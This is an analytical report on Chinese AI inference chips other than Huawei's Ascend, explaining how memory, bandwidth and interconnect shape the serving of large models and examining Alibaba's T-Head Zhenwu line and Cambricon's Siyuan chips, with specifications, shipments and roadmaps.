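# Chinese AI chips for running large models, other than Huawei's Ascend

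## What a chip needs in order to serve a very large model

Six Chinese companies besides Huawei sell data-centre chips that can run large AI models. T-Head belongs to the internet group Alibaba, and Kunlunxin to its rival Baidu. Cambricon, Moore Threads and MetaX are independent designers, and Hygon started in server processors. All six sell accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. Part of their market exists because the United States has restricted exports of the best American accelerators to China since October 2022. The quality of the Chinese chips matters because a model is widely useful only to someone with the chips to run it for many people at once. The model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training produces, are only a file. Chinese developers give many such files away, and a thief could copy one that its owner keeps secret. *The Huawei-DeepSeek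 Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, as a company that has models but cannot buy the computing power it needs. How far export controls limit what China can do with a strong model therefore depends in part on how well these six companies' chips handle inference, also called serving, which means running a trained model to answer requests.

### From prompt to answer

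The operator copies the model's weights into the accelerators' memory before the first request arrives, and they stay there for as long as the service runs. On most AI chips this is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor. HBM is the most expensive part of the package, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

A request then goes through two phases, both familiar to anyone who has used a chatbot (Lockwood, 2026, *What are KV caches really?*). Prefill happens during the pause before the answer starts, when the chips process all the prompt's tokens, each roughly a word, in parallel. Decode produces the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before it, so the chips have to make a complete pass through the model for every token of the answer.

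During prefill the chips also build the KV cache, which decode will need. A model consists of many layers of computation, and at each layer every token yields two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model uses to determine which earlier tokens bear on later ones. The server keeps these lists in memory so that, for each new word, the chips compute only the newest token instead of reprocessing the entire conversation. The cache grows with the conversation and shares memory with the weights.

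Storing caches matters more now that people use models as agents, which call tools, read the results and continue for dozens of steps. Every step sends the whole history again. *What is Prompt Caching, Anyway?* cites a measurement from April 2026 in which 77% of the input tokens sent to Anthropic's Claude through its API came from a cache. Operators need somewhere to keep the caches between steps, or their chips must repeat the same prefill each time.

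A very large model does not fit on one chip, so the operator splits it across several. One method gives each chip a slice of every layer, and the chips then combine their partial results. Another puts successive layers on successive chips. Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Operators can also split these models by putting different experts on different chips. All of these methods put traffic on the interconnect, the links that carry data between chips working on one model.

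### Why memory sets the pace of decode

For each token, every parameter the model uses takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. If each parameter occupies one byte, a chip decoding for a single user performs about two operations for every byte it reads from memory. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that is still the usual standard of comparison, can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second and has a memory bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes a second (Golden, Wu and colleagues, *The xPU-athalon*, 2026). It can therefore perform about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Because decoding for one user requires only about two, its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

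Servers get more out of each reading of the weights by batching, which means computing the next token for many users together. One reading can then produce a hundred tokens for a hundred users. Tom's Hardware, describing a benchmark of inference systems, notes that a chip's total output is highest when it serves many clients at once, though each client gets a slower answer. The gain is limited because users share the weights but not the caches, so every additional conversation takes up memory and adds its own data to read. It is also limited in a mixture-of-experts model, where a batch of a hundred tokens is divided among the experts and any one expert may process only three or four of them.

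Prefill is limited mainly by arithmetic. The chips process a prompt of 27,000 tokens as a batch, so they use each byte of weights they fetch for many tokens. Golden and colleagues found that the accelerators they tested drew 75 to 100% of their rated power during prefill, while Nvidia's fell to 50 to 60% during decode, as expected if the processors spend much of that time waiting for data. Some operators now run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, which *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) identifies as one of the main optimisations in production systems. With this arrangement, a chip with strong arithmetic but poor memory can still be useful for prefill.

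Peak operations per second, the number that heads most data sheets, is therefore a poor guide to serving. *Why Everyone in China Wants an AI Inference Chip* (Tech Buzz China, 2026) illustrates this with Nvidia's chips. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes (TB) a second from its memory, the H200 that followed it reads 4.8, and the B200, a generation later, reads 8. Nvidia kept raising memory bandwidth because faster arithmetic units help little if the data does not reach them. Huawei's Ascend 950DT provides a better test. It has 17% of the peak 8-bit arithmetic of Nvidia's GB200 and half the memory bandwidth. According to DeepSeek's production figures, reported in TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, it decodes at about 30% of the GB200's speed and handles prefill at about a third of it. An estimate based on peak arithmetic would have been a little over half the true value. The same card produced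 2,469 tokens a second before DeepSeek rewrote its software and spread the model's experts over 64 cards instead of 32, and about 6,800 afterwards, a gain that no data sheet would have shown. Epoch AI, a research group, has responded with an Inference Performance Index that counts memory and links as well as arithmetic (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*).

### Sixteen chips and a trillion parameters

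The following example uses illustrative round numbers to make the sums easy to follow. They do not describe any particular supplier's chip.

The weights of a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fill 1,000 gigabytes (GB). Holding them takes at least 11 chips with 96 GB of memory each, 7 with 144 GB, or 5 with 216 GB, but these minimums leave almost no room for conversations. Two ordinary servers, each with eight of the 96 GB chips, hold 1,536 GB, which leaves 536 GB for the KV cache. If a long conversation takes 5 GB of that cache, about 107 fit at the same time.

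One decode step for a full batch has to read practically all of the model's weights. Kimi K2, a real model of this size that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them, or 3.2%, per token, according to The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek*. If 107 tokens each picked their 3.2% independently and evenly, they would together miss only about 3% of the weights. At 2 TB a second per chip, the sixteen chips read 32 TB a second and get through 1,000 GB in about 31 milliseconds. Each user then receives about 32 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read, and the sixteen chips together produce about 3,400 tokens a second.

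That is an upper limit, because it ignores losses in links and software and counts only the weights. A model that also rereads all 107 caches in full moves another 535 GB per step. Each step then takes 48 milliseconds, each user gets 21 tokens a second, and the total drops to about 2,200 tokens a second. Models that store or read less of the past fall between these two results.

Arithmetic takes up little of the decode time. At two operations per active parameter, 107 tokens need 6.8 trillion operations. If each chip had a peak of 500 trillion operations a second, a quarter of the H100's, the sixteen could finish in under one of the 31 milliseconds. Doubling the memory bandwidth would therefore nearly double the decode output, while doubling the peak would barely change it. Arithmetic is the main limit in prefill, where a prompt of 27,000 tokens takes these chips at least 0.2 seconds to compute,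 several times as long as reading the weights once.

PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs* lists AMD's MI455X with 432 GB of memory and 23.3 TB a second of memory bandwidth. Three of those chips would hold the same model with space for 59 conversations, and by the same weights-only calculation they would produce about 4,100 tokens a second. They would outperform the sixteen chips, though the sixteen would still provide a usable service.

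### GPUs and more specialised accelerators

The calculations above consider only a chip's memory, bandwidth and arithmetic capacity, so they apply to every kind of accelerator. But accelerators differ considerably in how much of the chip a programmer can control. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, descends from chips that drew images for games. It has many small processors that can run almost any parallel program, plus units for matrix multiplication, the operation AI models need most. More specialised designs, the best known of which is Google's TPU, devote a larger share of the silicon to matrix arithmetic and leave more of the planning to a compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip.

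The American firm Groq makes a chip specialised for memory bandwidth. It has less than a tenth of the H100's peak arithmetic but 80 TB a second of bandwidth, because all its memory is on the processor itself. Golden and colleagues measured Groq's service on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it took 30% as long as an H100 to deliver each token. But each Groq chip has only 0.23 GB of memory, so the trillion-parameter model above would need more than 4,300 of them. When they modelled Llama-3.1-70B, the number of accelerators needed ranged from 2 to 576 depending on the platform, and Groq's lead in decode disappeared once they counted the time the chips spend exchanging data.

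Limited software support is the other drawback. Groq and its competitor SambaNova support a few hundred of the 3,000 or more operations in PyTorch, the framework in which most researchers write their models. Golden and colleagues spent about a year and a half on coordination and compiler problems before they got a Llama model running on nine Groq racks, and they could run only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand.

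Unlike Groq's chips, those of the six Chinese suppliers keep the model in separate memory beside the processor, as Nvidia's do. Moore Threads, MetaX and Hygon build GPUs or similar chips, Cambricon and Kunlunxin build more specialised processors, and T-Head uses its own term, "parallel processing units", for its Zhenwu chips. In practice, the chips differ mostly in how much work it takes to move programs to them from CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

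### Why a chip that cannot train a frontier model can still serve one

Training a frontier model is a single job spread across tens of thousands of chips. Somala and Bye (2026) stress in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that performance at this scale depends heavily on how fast the chips communicate and how well software coordinates them. The chips must repeatedly combine their results, so slow links delay the whole cluster, and a faulty part can stop the run.

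Operators can serve a model by running many separate copies, each on a dozen to a few dozen chips, that don't need to communicate with each other. If a chip fails, the operator temporarily loses one copy and sends its users to others. An owner of 10,000 chips like those in the example could run 625 copies without closely linking more than sixteen chips. Engineers also have time to tune the software for a chip that is hard to work with, because a deployed model repeats the same operations for months, while training code changes with each generation of models.

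Chinese practice fits this. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that many Chinese teams ran inference on Huawei chips and saved their scarce Nvidia chips for large training runs. By July 2026 this division looked close to official policy. Tech Buzz China relays a report from that month that Beijing was considering letting selected companies import fewer than 200,000 H200s, for training only, while domestic chips handled inference.

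### Where serving gets hard

The most obvious limit to this argument is the size of the newest Chinese models. Frontier-scale here means about a trillion parameters or more, which is too many for one chip or for one eight-chip server of the older Chinese designs (eight 96 GB chips hold 768 GB). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* names Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the leading Chinese model of November 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, uses 104 billion of them per token, and accepts a million tokens of context, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters. Some important models are well below frontier scale, such as Tencent's Hy3, which has 295 billion parameters and uses 21 billion per token.

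Fewest chips that hold the weights alone, at one byte per parameter:

| Model | Parameters | 96 GB chips | 144 GB chips | 216 GB chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent Hy3 | 295 billion | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 17 | 12 | 8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 30 | 20 | 13 |

Developers increasingly store each parameter in half a byte, which roughly halves these counts. At a full byte, Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 32 of the 96 GB chips. That would leave 272 GB to spare, enough for 54 of the 5 GB conversations, so this setup would use twice the hardware of the earlier example to serve half as many users.

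Long contexts take up the same spare memory. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that long agent sessions now dominate the traffic of production systems, and their benchmark for such work runs to a million tokens of context. If each cache in the sixteen-chip example grows from 5 GB to 50 GB, only ten conversations fit. Each read of the weights then serves fewer conversations, and total output falls from about 2,200 tokens a second to about 400. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts that a shortage of computing power will hit long agent sessions hardest. Better model design can greatly reduce the memory needed. DeepSeek says that V4 needs 90% less cache memory than its predecessor, V3.2. The 5 GB in the example could therefore be far too high for one model and too low for another.

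Slow links affect the two phases differently, so their effect is harder to express as a single figure. For illustration, suppose a model of 60 layers sends each token to eight experts per layer as a list of 7,000 one-byte numbers and gets a list of the same size back from each. That comes to 6.7 megabytes of traffic per token. For the 27,000-token prompt, each of the sixteen chips has to send about 11 GB. By Blablová and Rahman's figures, Nvidia's NVLink moves up to 900 GB a second per chip and the common PCIe 4.0 connection moves 64. The transfer therefore takes about 13 milliseconds over NVLink and 180 over PCIe, which is nearly as long as the arithmetic takes. In decode the volume is small, but each token requires 120 exchanges, one after another. A delay of 0.05 milliseconds in each adds 6 milliseconds to a 31-millisecond step. These delays are the reason for the supernode, a rack or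 group of racks whose accelerators are linked closely enough to serve one model together.

A test that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis designed for coding agents involves all three difficulties. Nvidia ran it with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model of 1.6 trillion parameters, on its H200 and on the GB300, which comes in racks of 72 linked chips, and counted how many agents each could support at a required speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per chip on the GB300 and 1.4 on the H200. Nvidia has an interest in promoting its newer chips, and a more relaxed speed requirement would probably have narrowed the gap. Still, the H200 supported this few agents even though it has more than twice the memory bandwidth of the illustrative chips above.

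## Alibaba's T-Head: the Zhenwu chips

T-Head shipped more accelerators in 2025 than any of the other five suppliers, and Alibaba now rents out racks of T-Head chips that serve models of more than 2 trillion parameters. Alibaba formed T-Head in 2018 by merging its research academy's chip team with an embedded-processor maker it had bought, according to ITHome's *阿里巴巴 CEO 吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥芯片训练下一代模型，百炼基于国产芯片提供模型推理服务* (2026). T-Head sells its AI accelerators under the name Zhenwu, after a Daoist guardian deity, and also designs server processors and storage controllers.

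Alibaba publishes each chip's amount of memory and the speed of its links to neighbouring chips, but not the figures needed to determine how fast it can serve a model. Outsiders have to infer much of this from those two numbers and from what Alibaba says it runs on the chips.

### From the 810E to the J900

T-Head made the Zhenwu 810E public on 29 January 2026 by releasing its specifications (Chen, 2026, *T-Head Unveils Specs of Its AI Chip*). The chip had already been in use for some time. Geopolitechs' *Zhenwu AI chip and Alibaba's three-pillar AI stack* describes several clusters inside Alibaba Cloud with tens of thousands of chips, and the roadmap in Digital Citizen's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu M890 AI chip with 144GB HBM3* dates the chip to the second quarter of 2024. Each 810E has 96 GB of HBM2e, an older generation of HBM. According to ServerNews, it also has seven links to other chips,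 which together carry 700 GB a second.

At most 16 of these chips can work as one closely linked group. Together they have 1,536 GB of memory, which is enough for a model with a trillion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and fits only if the operator stores each one in half a byte.

The M890, launched on 20 May 2026, has 144 GB of memory and 800 GB a second of link bandwidth, close to the 900 GB a second of Nvidia's NVLink. The bigger change is in how many chips can work together. T-Head's own switch chip, the ICN Switch 1.0, connects 64 M890s at full bandwidth, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance*. Digital Citizen gives the switch's delay as under 150 billionths of a second. In the earlier example, each token needed 120 exchanges between chips, so the switches would add only about 0.02 milliseconds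 per token. The software that starts and finishes each exchange probably adds far more.

Alibaba unveiled the V900 on 22 September 2026. TrendForce reported that T-Head's May roadmap had scheduled the chip for the third quarter of 2027, but Alibaba has since moved mass production up to the first quarter of that year. The only public details of the J900 are its name, a date and a promise of better performance.

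| | 810E | M890 | V900 | J900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | In use before its January 2026 launch | Launched May 2026 | Production planned for first quarter of 2027 | Planned for third quarter of 2028 |
| Memory | 96 GB HBM2e | 144 GB HBM3 | 216 GB | Not published |
| Bandwidth between chips | 700 GB/s | 800 GB/s | 1,200 GB/s | Not published |
| Claimed performance | – | 3 times the 810E | 3 times the M890 | "Major" gain |
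| Operations per second | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Memory bandwidth | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Process and manufacturer | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Power | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |

Memory bandwidth is the worst of these gaps because it determines decode speed. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* mistakenly gives the 810E's memory bandwidth as about 700 GB a second, which is the speed of the links between chips. At that memory bandwidth, the chip would need 137 milliseconds to read its 96 GB once, and a user on a fully loaded server would get about seven tokens a second. Alibaba has published nothing to imply that the bandwidth is that low, or to rule out a middling figure.

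### What "three times" can mean

Alibaba says that the M890 has three times the performance of the 810E and that the V900 has three times that of the M890. Neither claim can refer to memory capacity, which grew by half at each step, or to link bandwidth, which grew by 14% and then by half. TechNode's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (2026) describes the V900 claim as one about computing performance, so Alibaba probably means peak arithmetic. In that case, prefill might run up to three times as fast, but decode would speed up only as much as memory bandwidth increased. If bandwidth rose by half, as capacity did, a service that mostly produces long answers would run about 50% faster.

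A difference in number format could also exaggerate the V900's gain over the M890. Chips usually do about twice as many operations per second when the numbers they work on are half as long. The V900 natively handles formats from 32 bits down to 4, according to *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip* (2026). If T-Head compared the V900 at 8 bits with the M890 at 16, a 1.5-fold gain at equal precision would look threefold.

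The one figure in circulation for the M890's arithmetic speed appears in Peddie (2026), *Alibaba’s T-Head builds China’s Nvidia alternative*, which lists 0.6 petaFLOPS, or 600 trillion operations a second, at 16 bits. If that figure is right and the chip runs twice as fast at 8 bits, its 8-bit peak is about 60% of the H100's. If it runs no faster at 8 bits, its peak is about 30% of the H100's.

The same uncertainty affects the claim by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, that the V900 is the most powerful AI chip in China. Huawei's Ascend 960DT, due in the same quarter, performs 2 petaFLOPS at 8 bits, according to TechRadar's *Alibaba wants to expand data center capacity past 20 GW by 2032*. Three times Peddie's figure is 1.8 petaFLOPS. If the V900 reaches that at 16 bits, it could do about 3.6 at 8 bits and would be much faster than Huawei's chip. If it reaches 1.8 only at 8 bits, it would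 be slightly slower. Huawei's chip has more memory, 288 GB against 216, and faster links, 2,200 GB a second against 1,200. Huawei has also published a memory bandwidth, 9.6 TB a second.

Multiplying the two claims gives the V900 nine times the performance of an 810E, but the 810E's own performance is poorly established. TechNode (2026) cites unnamed industry insiders for the claim that the 810E roughly matches Nvidia's H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with the export rules. When the M890 appeared, Wccftech put "3x H20" in its headline, which triples the insiders' rough comparison as though it were a measurement.

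### One owner for the model, the chip and the cloud

Alibaba develops Qwen, one of the most widely used Chinese model families, runs it in its own cloud, and designs chips for that cloud. Caixin Global (2026) calls Alibaba the second technology company, after Google, to do all three.

T-Head's most immediate benefit from being part of Alibaba is a guaranteed first customer. An independent chip designer has to persuade a buyer to move working programs off Nvidia's CUDA before it sells anything. Alibaba's engineers can adapt Qwen to a Zhenwu chip once, and every customer who sends requests to Qwen then uses the chip without needing to know about it. The engineers can also choose a model's number format, number of experts or cache size to suit the memory and links that T-Head can provide. *Alibaba builds its own AI stack* (Peddie, 2026) makes this argument about tuning models, compilers, networking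 and silicon together. Alibaba has not released measurements of how much speed this tuning gains.

The other reason is financial. Wu told analysts on 20 August that chips and memory are the largest cost in an AI data centre and that sellers of commercial chips earn high margins. According to Eastmoney's Chinese account of the call, *阿里吴咏铭：平头哥芯片训练推理多样性国产第一* (2026), Wu expects AI hardware to pay for itself in three years at present margins, and in two and a half years or less as T-Head supplies more of the chips.

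Wu added that Alibaba Cloud earns about the same margin from hosting other developers' free models as from hosting Qwen. So Alibaba has a commercial reason to run any strong open model, including a competitor's, on its own chips, and it already does this with Moonshot's Kimi K3.

Alibaba has also begun to use Qwen in chip design. *Alibaba unveils roadmap on full-stack AI strategy* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen 3.8 Max worked with chip-design software for more than 60 hours. The model produced bus modules, the parts that carry data around a chip, with 42% less area and no loss of performance. Alibaba does not link the result to any particular Zhenwu chip.

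Geopolitechs, in an otherwise admiring account, acknowledges that the strategy is expensive and concentrates the risk. If a generation of Zhenwu chips arrives late, Alibaba's cloud and its model both have fewer chips to run on. Alibaba has kept buying other companies' chips, presumably partly for this reason.

### Software and supernodes

In July 2026, T-Head released the source code of the software stack for its Zhenwu chips (Wang, 2026, *Alibaba open-sources AI chip software, launches Zhenwu cloud supernode service*). The stack sits between a model written in a general framework and the instructions the chip carries out. With the source code, an outside team can write an operation the chip does not yet support, or find out why an existing one is slow, without waiting for T-Head's engineers. Alibaba Cloud's ordinary customers rely less on those engineers than do companies that want to run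 their own models on Zhenwu chips. T-Head needs more such companies to sell beyond its parent.

Wu stresses that T-Head's accelerators are GPUs and can train models as well as serve them, and considers this unusual among Chinese chips. A GPU design should make programs written for Nvidia's hardware easier to port, though porting them still takes work.

Also in July, Alibaba Cloud opened a supernode service that lets customers rent 64 linked M890s. TechRadar's *Rent a supernode by the hour* notes that Alibaba offers it only from Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, and publishes neither a price nor power figures. The chips are housed in a Panjiu AL128 rack, which holds 128 accelerators. Each rented unit is presumably half a rack, because full-bandwidth switching covers 64 chips.

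Sixty-four M890s hold 9,216 GB, six times as much as the largest 810E group. At one byte per parameter, Qwen 3.8 Max takes 2,400 GB, which leaves 6,816 GB for conversations, enough for about 1,360 at 5 GB each or 136 at 50 GB. Response speed depends on the memory bandwidth, which is unpublished. If each M890 reads 2 TB a second, the supernode needs about 19 milliseconds to read all the weights, which limits each user to 53 tokens a second when the batch is large. At 4 TB a second, the limit is 107. Reading the caches and moving data between chips would lower both figures.

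In the English transcript of the August call, Statementdog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Wu says that the M890 supernode efficiently runs models of more than 2 trillion parameters and that Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max already run on it for outside customers. This is good evidence that a Chinese accelerator other than Huawei's can serve a frontier-scale model commercially. Alibaba gave no count of users, tokens per second or supernodes in operation, so the scale of this service is unclear.

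### Serving 5 to 10 trillion parameters

Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in November 2026 and plans to scale the next two generations, Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5, to between 5 and 10 trillion parameters. Alibaba says one M890 supernode can already handle a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters. Such a model fits only in a compact number format, because at one byte per parameter its weights take 10,000 GB, 784 GB more than the supernode holds. At half a byte per parameter they take 5,000 GB, which leaves room for about 840 conversations of 5 GB each.

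Fewest chips that hold the weights alone, at one byte and at half a byte per parameter:

| Model size | 810E | M890 | V900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 trillion (Qwen 3.8 Max) | 25 / 13 | 17 / 9 | 12 / 6 |
| 5 trillion | 53 / 27 | 35 / 18 | 24 / 12 |
| 10 trillion | 105 / 53 | 70 / 35 | 47 / 24 |

Alibaba's models are set to grow faster than the memory of its chips. A 10-trillion-parameter model would have about four times as many weights as Qwen 3.8 Max, but the V900 has only 50% more memory than the M890. At half a byte per parameter, one copy of the larger model would need at least 24 V900s, while Qwen 3.8 Max needs at least 9 M890s. Each decode step for a large batch would also have to read about four times as many bytes. On 64 M890s, with an assumed memory bandwidth of 2 TB a second per chip, the 10-trillion-parameter model would give each user at most 26 tokens a second at the same precision.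 That is fast enough for reading but slow for an agent that has to get through dozens of steps.

The V900's faster interconnect helps here, as does its native support for 4-bit numbers, which lets it compute directly on weights stored in half a byte. Alibaba may also keep its largest models for difficult tasks and send most requests to smaller ones. It has not said how many parameters Qwen 4.5 or Qwen 5 will use for each token, and the compute needed for prefill depends much more on that number than on the total parameter count.

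### Half a million chips, and who uses them

The market research firm IDC counted 265,000 T-Head accelerators shipped in 2025. T-Head ranked second in China to Huawei, which shipped 812,000, and well ahead of Kunlunxin and Cambricon, which shipped about 116,000 each. In May 2026, Alibaba put its own total at more than 560,000 Zhenwu chips since the line began. The other 295,000 or so must have shipped before 2025 or in the first months of 2026, unless Alibaba counts chips that IDC leaves out.

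Nearly all of these chips belong to the older generation. Wu said in August that the previous generation alone had passed 500,000 units. Peddie's report on the M890 attributes the 560,000 figure to that chip, which cannot be right for a product launched the same day. Alibaba repeated the 560,000 total in September, four months after first giving it, and has published no separate number for the M890.

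Alibaba had more than 400 outside customers for the chips by May and more than 650 by early August. They include the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the carmaker XPeng and State Grid, which runs most of China's power network. China Daily also lists China Telecom, the carmaker FAW and SPD Bank. These counts do not show how much of the computing goes to outside customers, since one may rent eight chips and another thousands.

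Alibaba has not disclosed how many of the chips it uses for its own work. Most are probably in its data centres, including those used by outside customers, who typically rent them through Alibaba Cloud. One exception is a cluster of 10,000 Zhenwu chips in Shaoguan, in southern China, which China Telecom owns and operates, according to Capital Brief. Alibaba's accounts are unlikely to show the split between internal and outside use, because the company reports T-Head and its cloud division as a single segment from the June quarter on (Alibaba, 2026). T-Head's planned stock market listing in Hong Kong, for which it filed confidentially on 11 September, may give a better answer, since a public prospectus would normally show how much T-Head sells to its parent.

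### Which chip is the "second generation"?

On the August call Wu also said that T-Head's second-generation chip would tape out (go to the factory as a finished design) and enter production in the second half of 2026. TechNode's English report, *Alibaba expects second-generation T-Head chip to tape out and enter production* (2026), seems to contradict the M890's launch in May, since the M890 followed the 810E and was already on sale.

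The Chinese wording resolves this. In Eastmoney's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：平头哥二代芯片预计今年下半年开始流片* (2026), Wu speaks of the second generation of *domestic* chip. In Eastmoney's longer account of the call, he distinguishes the previous generation, with its 500,000 units, from the first "fully domestic" generation, which began its full rollout in supernodes on Alibaba Cloud in August. The first domestic generation is the M890, so the second is almost certainly the V900, which Alibaba announced a month later as the next chip on its roadmap.

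The schedule is tight. If the V900 had not taped out by 20 August, Alibaba had at most seven months to get the first chips back, test them, fix any faults and start mass production by the end of March. According to TMTPost's *吴泳铭：平头哥自研AI芯片加速放量，承载内外部模型训练、推理需求*, Wu said in November only that volume production would come in 2027, and did not repeat that it would be in the first quarter.

Wu's wording is also the best available clue to where the chips come from. If the M890 is the first fully domestic Zhenwu chip, the 810E must have relied on foreign factories or parts for its processor, memory or packaging. Alibaba has not named a manufacturer for either chip, or for the V900. American export controls largely prevent Chinese designers from using TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's accelerators. The obvious alternative is SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, but Bloomberg reported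 in September that it was unclear whether Alibaba works with SMIC. Wu also did not say whether "fully domestic" covers the M890's memory, which may therefore be foreign.

The half-million chips T-Head has already shipped show that it can design an accelerator that hundreds of customers use, but they are a poor guide to how many M890s and V900s Chinese factories can make for it.

### The 500,000-chip cluster

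Wu presented the V900 as able to work in clusters of up to 500,000 chips. TechRadar notes that this may be a design limit and that nobody has built such a system. One full cluster would need almost as many chips as T-Head had shipped in total by May, or nearly two years of output at the 2025 rate.

Electricity would be easier to get than the chips. If each accelerator drew 700 watts, the rating of Nvidia's H200, together they would draw 350 megawatts, less than a tenth of the roughly 4 gigawatts that the bank Nomura estimates Alibaba's data centres have now. A V900 may well need more than 700 watts, but even at twice that, the chips would still be harder to get than the power.

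Wu said at the same event that shortages across the supply chain "are currently limiting the speed" at which Alibaba can expand. Demand is high enough that Nvidia chips Alibaba bought in 2018 and 2020 still run at close to full load. By 19 November Wu was saying that Alibaba might lower its target, set two months earlier, of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. HK01's *阿里巴巴業績會｜擬下調算力目標及資本開支 押注平頭哥國產算力* reports that Wu expects 2027 and 2028 to be the tightest years for computing power in China, and that a new American export rule will affect Alibaba's products and services in 2027.

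Alibaba plans to prioritize training when it allocates the chips it gets. It is already training the next generation of Qwen on T-Head hardware. According to Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026), Wu expects T-Head to supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips after 2027, with the flagship chips going first to model development at Alibaba and its closest partners. Alibaba intends to buy a wider range of chips for inference, including some from other Chinese suppliers.

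## Cambricon: the Siyuan chips and the plan for half a million units

Cambricon does not own a cloud or a family of models, so unlike T-Head it has to find an outside buyer for every chip. It has done this better than any other independent Chinese designer. Its revenue in the first three quarters of 2025 was several times that of other Chinese AI-chip start-ups, and nearly ten times that of some, according to TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025). Cambricon gives out few technical details of its current flagship, the Siyuan 590, but its Shanghai listing requires it to publish quarterly accounts, which can be used to check how many chips it sells.

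### From a phone processor to the Siyuan 590

Chen Tianshi, a computer scientist from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, founded Cambricon in 2016. Its first product was a design for the AI unit of a phone processor. Huawei used the design in its Mate 10 but later switched to its own AI unit, and Cambricon lost a key customer, according to the online lecturer ZOMI's slides *寒武纪の产品形态* (2023). Data-centre chips brought in 99.98% of Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to UDN's *寒武紀上半年賺人民幣逾21億元 營收增幅逐季放緩* (2026).

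Cambricon calls these chips machine-learning processors, or MLUs. It designed its own instruction set for them, the basic commands that the hardware carries out. The 590 uses the fifth generation of this design, according to *国产算力芯片中军，迎接智算时代历史机遇* (2025), a report on the company by the broker First Shanghai Securities.

The US government put Cambricon on its Entity List in 2022, according to the China AI Semiconductor Intelligence Portal (2026), an unsigned database. Suppliers need a licence to send American goods or technology to a company on the list, and the rules can also apply to foreign factories that use American equipment. Cambricon's main loss was TSMC, which had made its earlier Siyuan 290 on a 7-nanometre process.

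The change of manufacturer probably delayed the 590. Cambricon released the chip in 2023, and ZOMI's slides from that year still list it as a TSMC chip. TrendForce estimates that SMIC makes it on the N+2 process, and dates volume production to the third quarter of 2024. Engineers have to redo much of a chip's physical layout to move it to another factory, which could account for part of the wait.

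### How close the chips come to Nvidia's

In ZOMI's comparison of Cambricon's chips with Nvidia's A100, the column for the 590 contains little beyond the word "awaited". The figures for its predecessors are more complete:

| | Siyuan 290 | MLU370-X8 card (two Siyuan 370s) | Nvidia A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 512 trillion | 256 trillion | 624 trillion |
| Memory | 32 GB HBM2 | 48 GB LPDDR5 | 80 GB HBM |
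| Bandwidth between chips or cards | 600 GB/s | 200 GB/s | 600 GB/s |
| Power | 350 W | 250 W | 400 W |

First Shanghai says the 590's overall performance is close to that of the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020. The broker was recommending Cambricon's shares and cites no measurement, but the claim is plausible. TrendForce estimates that the 590 performs 15 to 20% better than the 290 because it has more computing units and newer memory. If that gain applies to peak arithmetic, the chip can do about 590 to 615 trillion 8-bit operations a second, slightly fewer than the A100 and about 30% as many as the H100.

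ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a lower estimate, counting 170,000 Cambricon chips as 44,030 H100-equivalents, or 0.26 each. That is about 513 trillion operations a second per chip, roughly four-fifths of an A100. This is so close to the peak of the old 290 that it may be the 290's figure, in which case it is not separate evidence about the 590.

None of these estimates covers memory bandwidth, which mostly determines decode speed. Even the amount of memory is uncertain. If the 590 has 80 GB, like the A100, a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each needs at least 13 chips. If it has 32 GB, like the 290, the model needs at least 32. The true number is probably closer to 13, because Cambricon would struggle to sell a 32 GB chip for large language models in 2026.

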